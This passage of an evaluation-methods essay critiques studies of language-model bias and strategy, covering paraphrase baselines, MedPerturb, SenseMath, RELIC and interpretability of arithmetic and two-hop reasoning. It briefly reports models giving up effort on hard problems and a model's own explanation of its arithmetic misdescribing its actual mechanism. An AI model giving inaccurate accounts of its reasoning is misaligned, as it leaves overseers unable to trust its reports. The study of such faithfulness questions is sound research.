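where s is the standard deviation of Δ. It is one-sided, because the only question is whether the targeted edit changes the output more than the paraphrase does. To take invented numbers, if the mean is 0.02, s is 0.1 and N is 100, then t = 2 and p is about 0.02. That would be significant in a single test. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues ran 12 tests for each model and measure, so they required p to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. This takes a t of about 2.7.

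### Flip rate and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model's answer changes. It doesn't measure shifts in the model's confidence that leave the answer the same. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The model is now three times as likely to answer "no", but this doesn't count as a flip because "yes" is still its preferred answer. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 does count, although the probability has hardly changed.

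Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the shift itself. Let P and Q be the model's probabilities for each possible answer before and after the edit, and let M be their average, (P + Q)/2. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M),

where

KL(P, M) = Σ P(k) log₂ (P(k) / M(k))

and the sum runs over the possible answers k. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the model switches from certainty in one answer to certainty in another.

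For the drop from 0.95 to 0.85, M gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and "no" 0.10. The two KL terms are about 0.024 and 0.018, so the divergence is about 0.021. For the drop from 0.51 to 0.49, the divergence is about 0.0003. The larger shift has about 70 times the divergence, but only the smaller one counts as a flip.

In simulations with effects of known size, Jensen-Shannon divergence reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate usually missed. But it requires the model's next-token probabilities. These are unavailable for some commercial models, such as Claude, and they mean little when the answer is a long text instead of a choice between options.

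### The MedPerturb results

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) reported in *The MedPerturb Dataset* that language models are more sensitive than clinicians to a patient's gender and style of writing. They edited patient descriptions by swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain language ("maybe", "sort of") or adding colourful language ("wow", "really"). Four models and 36 medical students then answered three yes-or-no questions: should the patient self-manage at home, should the patient come in for a visit, and does the case call for resources such as a lab test?

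They measured stability by mutual information, which is high when the answer to the original description predicts the answer to the edited one well. It was higher for the clinicians than for the models. But it also depends on how much the answers vary. If a model answers "yes" to every question before and after the edit, the mutual information is zero, even though no answer has changed. With 99% "yes" answers, it can't exceed about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit when the answers are evenly split. The models nearly always recommended resources and hardly ever recommended self-management, so the clinicians may have scored higher partly because their answers varied more.

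Yang and colleagues repeated the gender and style part of the experiment with 100 patient descriptions and two Llama 3.1 models, and added matched paraphrases. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the answer changed after the targeted edit than after the paraphrase. Each cell lists the 8-billion-parameter model's result first, then the 70-billion-parameter model's.

| Edit | Self-manage at home? | Come in for a visit? | Needs resources? |
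|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 0 / 0 | +1 / 0 | 0 / +1 |
| Gender removed | −2 / 0 | −2 / −2 | −1 / −2 |
| Uncertain language | 0 / 0 | +2 / −10 | −1 / −3 |
| Colourful language | +17 / +2 | +6 / 0 | 0 / +1 |

The study tested each of the 24 combinations with five measures, including flip rate, Jensen-Shannon divergence and mutual information. Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant, all for the smaller model's response to colourful language. Three of these concern self-management and two concern visits, so they aren't five separate discoveries. None of the tests for gender was significant.

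This undermines the claim that the models are especially sensitive to gender. It doesn't undermine the claim that they are less stable than clinicians, because Yang and colleagues didn't give the paraphrases to any clinicians. If rewording changes models' answers more than clinicians' answers, a hospital has reason to worry whatever the cause.

A later study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), addresses this concern more directly. It compared five models with ten physicians, using the majority opinion on the unedited case as the correct answer. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on unedited cases, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but its score fell by about 10 percentage points when the patient used colourful language.

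Some edits might have changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority opinion stayed the same. Averaged over the four edits, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians were stable largely because of how the cases were chosen, so comparing the models with them isn't fair. The models' losses are still good evidence that they changed their advice when most physicians would not have. But the study used the physicians' judgement as the reference, not a paraphrase, so it can't show whether the edits to gender had more effect than any other rewording would.

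### Using the direction of the change

Divergence and flip rate measure how much the output changes but not in which direction. A signed regression is better when testers have reason to expect a particular direction, because random shifts tend to cancel out and leave any consistent bias visible.

Yang and colleagues used one on short professional biographies of professors and nurses, half of them men and half women. They asked two Qwen3 models which of the two professions each person had, expecting that changing a man into a woman would make "professor" less likely. For each biography, the regression is

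Δ = β × d + ε.

Here Δ is the log-odds of "professor" for the gender-swapped biography minus the log-odds for its paraphrase. The direction d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and ε is the remaining variation. Because d is always +1 or −1, the estimate of β is the average of d × Δ.

Suppose a swap to female lowers the log-odds of "professor" by 1 and a swap to male raises them by 0.5. Multiplying the first change by +1 and the second by −1 gives −1 and −0.5, so both count as evidence of the same bias. If swapping gender in either direction also raised the log-odds by 0.3, this would add 0.3 to the first product and subtract 0.3 from the second, leaving their average unchanged.

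In the larger set of 4,472 biographies, β was −0.52 for Qwen3-8B and −0.49 for Qwen3-32B, neither plausibly due to chance. Swapping the gender to female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. But the swap changed only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, because the models were usually so confident that a shift of half a unit in log-odds did not change their answer. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate for Qwen3-8B was no longer significant (p = 0.09), but the regression result was as clear as before. The comparison with paraphrases can therefore detect a real effect even when it rarely changes an answer.

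The same reasoning shows a weakness in their re-analysis of DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people whose race, gender and age the experimenter can vary. For Llama 3.1 70B, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.0 over 70 scenarios, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. None of the 14 demographic changes they tested had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, but they used only unsigned measures, which ignore the direction of a shift. Such measures can't distinguish a consistent shift of 1.0 from shifts of the same size that paraphrases could produce, up in some scenarios and down in others. A signed comparison with the paraphrases would have been more informative.

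They also re-ran Q-Pain, a test of whether models refuse pain treatment to some groups more often than to others. GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, treated the two groups significantly differently in 5 of 28 pairs, and in four of those five, paraphrasing also had a significant effect. This is weak evidence against bias, because two effects can both be significant while one is much larger. A signed regression comparing Asian and white men, with paraphrases as the baseline, is better evidence. It found no significant difference (p = 0.43).

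### Edits that should reverse the answer

All of these edits were meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, unlike minimal pairs such as those in CORE-100, which are meant to reverse it. The table shows the expected flip rates, in percent, for three simple strategies when an experimenter swaps the patient's gender, assuming that rewording alone changes 14% of a model's answers.

| Strategy | Gender determines the answer | Gender is irrelevant |
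|---|---|---|
| Use gender only when relevant, without slips | 100 | 0 |
| Ignore gender and all other wording | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore gender but react to rewording | 14 | 14 |

When an edit should reverse the answer, a model is wrong if it gives the same answer as before. Sensitivity to wording can't easily pass for success on such a test, because a 14% rate of change from rewording alone is far below the expected 100%. Yang and colleagues showed this by swapping the patient's gender and asking "Is this patient male?" Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 87% of cases and the 70B model in 96%, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. This checked that their method isn't too strict to detect a strong effect. To check that it isn't too lenient, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older, which had little or no effect.

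When the edit should leave the answer unchanged, every flip is an error, and the edit may flip answers no more often than rewording does. The conclusion then depends on the rewording baseline. A model can also have a low flip rate without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B recommended resources for 99% of the unedited descriptions, so few edits could have changed its answers to that question, whatever strategy it used.

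### Choosing a baseline

Besides paraphrases, Yang and colleagues used a baseline that added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." Colourful language flipped the 70B model's advice about self-management 10 percentage points more often than the added sentence did, but only 2 points more often than matched paraphrases did. The matched comparison seems fairer, because colourful edits typically changed over half as many tokens as the original contained, far more than one added sentence does.

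However, it is hard to reword so much of a text without changing its meaning. One long paraphrase of the question about sneezing adds that the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and asks whether it is urgent. Either addition could reasonably affect a doctor's advice. If many paraphrases change the meaning, the baseline is too high and a real effect may not exceed it. This could explain why the 70B model changed its advice about visits 10 points less often after uncertain language than after the paraphrase.

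The gender edits were small, and 98% of their paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the intended size. But the incidental effects of two edits can still differ when they change the same number of words. Replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense" changes the description of the pain, which is medically relevant, whereas gender should be irrelevant.

Another control is repeated sampling, in which the experimenter gives the model the same prompt several times. This measures the randomness in how the model picks its words but not its sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues took ten answers to each prompt and found that the effect exceeded this randomness in 14 of the 24 combinations in the MedPerturb experiment. Twelve of those 14 showed no significant effect compared with paraphrases. However, the two tests use different statistics, so we can't attribute the whole difference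 to the choice of baseline.

The distinction also matters outside medicine. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for the causes of a model's unexpected behaviour by editing prompts and sampling 30 responses to each version. In one case, it attributed a coding error to misleading parameter names. Sampling 30 responses reduces the influence of chance, but to show that the names' meaning matters, one would also want to try other equally misleading names. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it is often difficult to design an edit that isolates the supposed cause.

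### When an edit doesn't exceed the baseline

A result may fail to reach significance because the test is too small. Suppose paraphrasing changes 6% of a model's answers and a gender swap changes 12%. With 100 patient descriptions, this difference would be between 1.4 and 2.5 standard errors, depending on how many of the same answers both edits change. The corrected threshold is about 2.6, so a test based on flip rates would usually miss this doubling. Jensen-Shannon divergence is more sensitive, but it can also miss small effects.

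Equal flip rates can also occur when gender has a real effect. If the incidental changes from swapping "he" and "she" flip fewer answers than an ordinary paraphrase does, an effect of gender could raise the swap's flip rate to match the paraphrase's. The comparison isolates gender only if the incidental changes in the two edits have about the same effect.

Reporting the range of effects that fit the data is therefore better than concluding that there is no effect. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MedQA, the gender swap changed 0.8 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, calculated from the p-value. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1.8 to 3.4 points, so the gender swap's true effect could be no larger than the paraphrase's, or large enough to change as many as 30 more answers out of 919.

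## Models that mix strategies, and checks against internal evidence

A model's strategy is easiest to identify if the model uses the same one throughout a task. The cipher experiments cast doubt on whether GPT-4 does this, since no single strategy could produce its accuracy curve. A model may also switch strategies when the prompt changes, when problems get harder, or partway through a solution. An average score doesn't reveal these switches, so experimenters have to look for them separately.

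### Two ways to multiply 98 by 34

You can multiply 98 by 34 digit by digit, or you can notice that 98 is 100 − 2 and calculate 3,400 − 68 = 3,332. In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often five models used quick methods like the second one. They call these methods shortcuts, but here the word means something valid and desirable. The second method gives the exact answer, and a person who is good at mental arithmetic would use it.

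SenseMath has 4,800 multiple-choice problems with numbers of 2, 4, 8 or 16 digits. Each problem that suits a quick method has a control with the same wording but numbers for which the method isn't supposed to work. The default prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A "number sense" prompt asked for easy calculations, intuition and estimation, and a strict prompt banned estimation, rounding and shortcuts. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each response used a quick method. The table shows the percentage of responses to four-digit problems that used one.

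| Model | Default, suitable | Default, control | Number sense, suitable | Number sense, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 18 | 77 | 78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20 | 1 | 68 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37 | 25 | 86 | 88 |
| Qwen3-30B | 39 | 33 | 86 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 24 | 78 | 69 |

With the strict prompt, no model used a quick method in more than 9% of its responses to the suitable problems. So the same model may calculate the same problem in full or use a quick method, depending on one sentence in the prompt. Any description of a model's strategy for multiplication is therefore incomplete without the prompt. The default rates of 20% to 39% may also be lower than they would be with a neutral prompt, because a request for step-by-step reasoning encourages full calculation.

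The controls show whether the choice of method also depended on the numbers. By default, the models used quick methods 6 to 19 percentage points more often on the suitable problems than on the controls. The number sense prompt made the models use quick methods more often, but this difference disappeared for every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

With the number sense prompt, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the four-digit controls fell from 65% to 53%, while its accuracy on the suitable problems hardly changed. GPT-4.1-mini improved on both kinds. On eight-digit problems, its accuracy rose from 80% to 95% on the suitable ones and from 65% to 83% on the controls. The availability of a quick method can't explain this improvement, because the gain was at least as large on the controls. GPT-4.1-mini may have improved because the prompt asked for brief reasoning, so fewer responses were cut off by the 512-token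 limit.

Zhuang and colleagues also asked the models whether they could solve each problem much faster by mental arithmetic or a clever observation. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" every time, and they count its "yes" answers on the controls as overuse of shortcuts. But some of the controls do have a quick solution. One is 47 × 40, which is 50 × 40 − 3 × 40 = 1,880. Another is 33 × 87, with the options 3,031, 2,973, 3,187 and 2,871, none of which they say can be eliminated. The last digit must be 1, because 3 × 7 = 21, and the product must be less than 33 × 90 = 2,970, so the answer is 2,871. GPT-4o-mini did not distinguish the controls from the other problems, but its true error rate may be lower than reported.

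All the usage rates depend on GPT-4.1-mini's judgement. To check it, one person classified 100 responses and found quick methods in 40% of responses to the default prompt and 88% of responses to the number sense prompt. Across 20 groups of five responses each, the person's rates and the judge's correlated at 0.85 but differed by an average of 18.7 percentage points. The large difference between the two prompts would produce a high correlation by itself. The check therefore supports the finding that the prompt matters, but not the much smaller differences between suitable problems and controls.

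### From rules to guesswork as strings get longer

Strategy can also change with difficulty when the prompt stays the same. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, gave models a grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings of symbols, and asked whether it could produce a particular string. A tiny grammar might have these four rules:

- S → A B
- B → A B
- A → a
- B → b

Starting from S, we can replace symbols to get A B, then A A B, and finally a a b, so the grammar produces "aab". It can't produce "aba", because every string it produces ends in b.

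The test used 200 randomly generated grammars, some with hundreds of rules, and strings of up to 50 symbols. In spring 2025, the reasoning model o3 scored 70% and GPT-4.1 scored 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models did worse on longer strings and larger grammars.

Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify solutions written by three GPT-4.1 models. A solution was "rule-based" if it contained a full derivation or a rigorous demonstration that none existed, and "heuristic" if it relied on superficial features, for example by treating a long string as probably valid. A third label covered solutions containing a program. The share of rule-based solutions peaked at very short strings and then fell quickly as the models turned to guesswork.

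A model can reach the right answer by guesswork. In one case, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rejected a string because it didn't contain the symbol t27. The string was invalid, but t27 wasn't in the grammar, so any string that contained it would have been invalid too.

To validate the labels, members of the research team classified 62 solutions, balanced between short, medium and long strings and between valid and invalid ones. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of the human labels in 83% of cases and o4-mini in 68%, so they used GPT-5 as the judge. With 62 solutions, the standard error of GPT-5's agreement rate is about five percentage points. The 83% may also be slightly too high, because they used the same solutions to choose the judge and to estimate its accuracy.

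Would a judge with this many errors produce a false trend? Suppose GPT-5 mislabels 17% of solutions of each kind, whatever the length of the string. If the true share of rule-based solutions is p, the measured share is

0.83p + 0.17(1 − p) = 0.17 + 0.66p.

A true fall from 80% to 20% would then look like a fall from 70% to 30%. Such errors make a real shift look smaller and can't create one. The trend could be false only if the error rate changed with string length, for instance if GPT-5 was worse at recognising a complete proof for long strings. The validation sample included strings of different lengths, but Petty and colleagues give only the overall agreement. They also warn that the judge may have been too generous, because it didn't check every step of the derivations it labelled rule-based.

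The number of tokens the models wrote is separate evidence about their strategy. Standard methods for this problem take a number of steps proportional to the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. The GPT-4.1 models wrote more as strings got longer, up to about the length where rule-based solutions became rarer, and then wrote less.

The chains of thought of o3 and o4-mini are hidden, but their token counts also peaked early and then fell. Petty and colleagues conclude that these models, too, were "quiet quitting" on hard problems. Accuracy on long strings was close to chance, which suggests that the models had not simply found a faster valid way to reject invalid strings. Such a method could exist, since the cubic figure is for a method that works on every string, but it would have kept accuracy high.

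### Changing strategy within one solution

The balance between strategies can shift even within a single solution. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) used problems like this one in *First Heuristic Then Rational*: Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. How many does Judy have? The shortest solution goes from Peggy to Walter to Judy. A model that looks for words from the question may instead turn to Judy's mother, who has nothing to do with the answer.

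Aoki and colleagues gave each model a correct solution up to a certain step and recorded whether it continued with the necessary fact or with a distractor designed for that step. The distractor either shared a name with the question or came first in the text. With several steps left, the models typically chose the distractor more than half the time. PaLM-2 and GPT-4 chose it less often as fewer steps remained. Aoki and colleagues suggest that a model can plan only a few steps ahead and relies on superficial cues when the answer is further away.

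A single score for the whole problem would combine the early, careless steps with the later, careful ones. However, each step had its own distractor, and some distractors may have been more tempting than others for reasons unrelated to how far the step was from the answer. The models are also old, and the experiment covered only artificial problems with a fixed number of steps.

### Splitting answers into reasoning, memorisation and guessing

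If models mix strategies, can we estimate how much they use each one? Radha and Goktas (2025), in *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, tried to do this by moving the correct answer between positions A, B, C and D. For a question q with the correct answer at position o, their equation is

P(correct) = M × s(o) + R × s_R + G × s_G.

M, R and G are the shares of memorisation, reasoning and guessing, which add up to 1. Each s is the probability that the corresponding strategy succeeds. "Memorisation" here means only a preference for one position, such as A. A model that had memorised the wording of the correct option would find it in any position, so this memorisation would be included in R as reasoning.

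Overall accuracy can't determine how often a model uses each strategy. Suppose that reasoning always succeeds, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and favouring a position succeeds every time if the correct answer is in that position and a quarter of the time otherwise. The table shows two models with very different mixtures.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 40% | 20% |
| Guessing | 60% | 0% |
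| Favouring a position | 0% | 80% |
| Accuracy, correct answer in favoured position | 55% | 100% |
| Accuracy, correct answer elsewhere | 55% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 55% |

Both models score 55% when the correct answer appears equally often in each position, although the first reasons twice as often. The share of each strategy is therefore not identifiable from the overall score, meaning that more than one set of shares fits it. Moving the correct answer to a different position tells the two models apart, because only the second model's accuracy depends on position.

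Under the same assumptions, the accuracies with the correct answer in the favoured position and elsewhere are

A_fav = M + R + G/4
A_other = M/4 + R + G/4.

Solving these, with M + R + G = 1, gives

M = (A_fav − A_other) / 0.75
R = (A_other − 0.25) / 0.75.

In Radha and Goktas's worked example, a model is right 80% of the time in the favoured position and 45% elsewhere. This gives shares of 47% for position, 27% for reasoning and 27% for guessing.

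These figures are only as accurate as the assumed success rates. For example, they assume that a model that favours position A is still right a quarter of the time when the answer is elsewhere, which is odd because a model that always chose A would then be wrong every time. Reasoning can also lead to wrong answers. The table shows how the estimated shares change when one assumption is varied at a time, with the accuracies kept at 80% and 45%.

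| Assumptions | Position | Reasoning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 27% | 27% |
| Favouring a position never succeeds elsewhere | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| Reasoning succeeds 80% of the time | 47% | 36% | 17% |

The data would be the same in all three cases, so the experimenter has to establish the success rates some other way, such as by checking which wrong options the model chooses. Errors from guessing should be spread evenly over the wrong options, while errors from a preference for A should mostly be A.

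Radha and Goktas applied the equation to GPT-4o-mini's answers to 198 difficult science questions from GPQA, given without a chain of thought. The model was right about 43% of the time when the correct answer was always at A and 24% when it was always at D, so position mattered. When D was wrong, the model still chose it about 10% of the time, compared with 20% to 25% for each of the other positions when they were wrong. These rates don't fit a mix of guessing evenly among the positions and favouring one of them.

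They report a correlation of 0.91 between a question's reasoning share and its accuracy, and take it as evidence that reliable answers come from reasoning. But by the formula above, R is the accuracy in the other three positions on a different scale, so a high correlation was almost inevitable. They also note that the equation predicts accuracy very well on questions with medium or high accuracy, but they calculated the shares from the same accuracies, so this doesn't test the equation either.

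The predictions were worse for questions with low accuracy. One likely reason is that none of the three assumed strategies can score below 25%, but a model with a misconception can, by choosing the same tempting wrong option nearly every time. R is then negative, which makes no sense as a share. The true strategy may be missing from the list, as it was for the children who added weight to distance.

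### Many narrow patterns inside an arithmetic model

Different mechanisms can give identical answers, so some experimenters look inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron's activation is a number that depends on the input. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including Llama3-8B, complete short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =".

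They first used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter. They recorded the model's activations on a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =". They then ran it on "226 − 68 =" again, but replaced one part's activations with those from the other sum. If this makes 158 less probable or 38 more probable, that part contributes to the answer.

Only some parts had a large effect, and researchers call this set of parts a circuit. Nikankin and colleagues checked the circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it with their averages. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with every part averaged out. The scale measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer, so this score doesn't mean that 96% of the sums were right. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a high score.

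Many of these neurons responded to a narrow pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. In a simplified, invented example, a second neuron might raise the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third might raise the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Only 158 fits all three patterns, though no neuron has carried out the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns of this general kind. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of sums.

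The answers alone could not show this. The model got all the studied sums right, and a bag of heuristics and the school method give the same answers on them, so none of these sums is a diagnostic item. The internal evidence also suggests looking for diagnostic items among numbers that few of the patterns cover.

The internal evidence is also uncertain. Nikankin and colleagues studied only models that answered immediately, on sums with two numbers. For Llama3-8B, the operands and results were at most 1,000. The researchers chose the categories of pattern by inspecting neurons, and counted a neuron as matching a category if the overlap exceeded 60%. A neuron that responds to a narrow pattern could also be one component of a more systematic procedure. Zhou and colleagues (2024) had earlier described models fine-tuned on addition in terms of periodic, wave-like features. Nikankin and colleagues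 regard these features as one part of a more complex mechanism, so researchers can describe the same kind of computation in more than one way.

### What a model writes about its method

The RELIC labels came from the models' own written solutions, so they are informative only if those solutions reflect how the models reached their answers. Petty and colleagues argue that chains of thought are misleading mainly when something in the prompt or the training pushes the model towards an answer, and that nothing in their prompts did so. Their argument is reasonable, but the experiments with planted hints show that a chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer.

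According to theoretical results they cite, a model can solve their task in general only if its chain of thought grows faster than the string. A model that writes just a few lines about a long string is therefore unlikely to have worked out a full derivation silently. A long derivation is less conclusive evidence of strategy, because the model might have settled on the answer first, though a correct derivation does prove that the string is valid.

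An explanation the model gives after answering is even weaker evidence. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one path estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit, and the two together gave 95. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It presumably learned this explanation from texts about arithmetic, separately from learning to add.

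A description of the school method would not have accurately described how this model adds. But the tracing relied on a simplified substitute for parts of the network, which may have missed some of what the original does. The result also doesn't apply directly to steps that a model writes before it answers. Once a model has written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", it can use that text in the next step, so it may actually be using the method it writes out.

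Even then, the written method describes only the larger steps. A model that follows SenseMath's strict prompt may write out a multiplication digit by digit and still get each small product from narrow patterns like those in Llama3-8B. The judge's label "computation" would be correct for the written solution but would not show how the model did each step.

### The missing link in a two-step question

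Some questions require an intermediate fact that the question doesn't mention. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model can go from the tower to France and then to Paris. But it could also get Paris directly, because texts often mention Paris with the Eiffel Tower. Asking the same question about the Sagrada Família would distinguish the two routes, since going through Spain leads to Madrid, while the direct association leads to Barcelona.

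Internal evidence can show whether a model represents the intermediate entity, here France or Spain, when it answers without a chain of thought. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes experiments with Patchscopes, a method that has a model translate its own activations into words. Biran and colleagues (2024) found that early layers identify the intermediate entity and later layers use it to find the answer. In other experiments, a representation of the intermediate entity appeared when a model seemed to be reasoning in two steps, but not on questions it could answer by direct association. When the experimenters removed such associations, performance fell by nearly a factor of three.

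Finding an intermediate entity such as "Spain" in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the answer. According to Pan and colleagues, LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the intermediate entity but often failed to apply it in the second step. A stronger test is to replace the representation of Spain with that of Italy and see whether the answer changes from Madrid to Rome. Pan and colleagues report that Li and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of reasoning in the middle layers and found that the intermediate results causally influenced the answer.

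Failing to find the entity isn't conclusive either, because the model might represent it in a form that the method can't read. A wrong answer also doesn't mean that the model skipped the intermediate step. Biran and colleagues traced many errors to models identifying the entity too late, with too few layers left for the second step. Some of these errors disappeared when they copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model more layers for that step. A purely behavioural test would have counted these errors as failures to reason in two steps, even though the model had completed the first.
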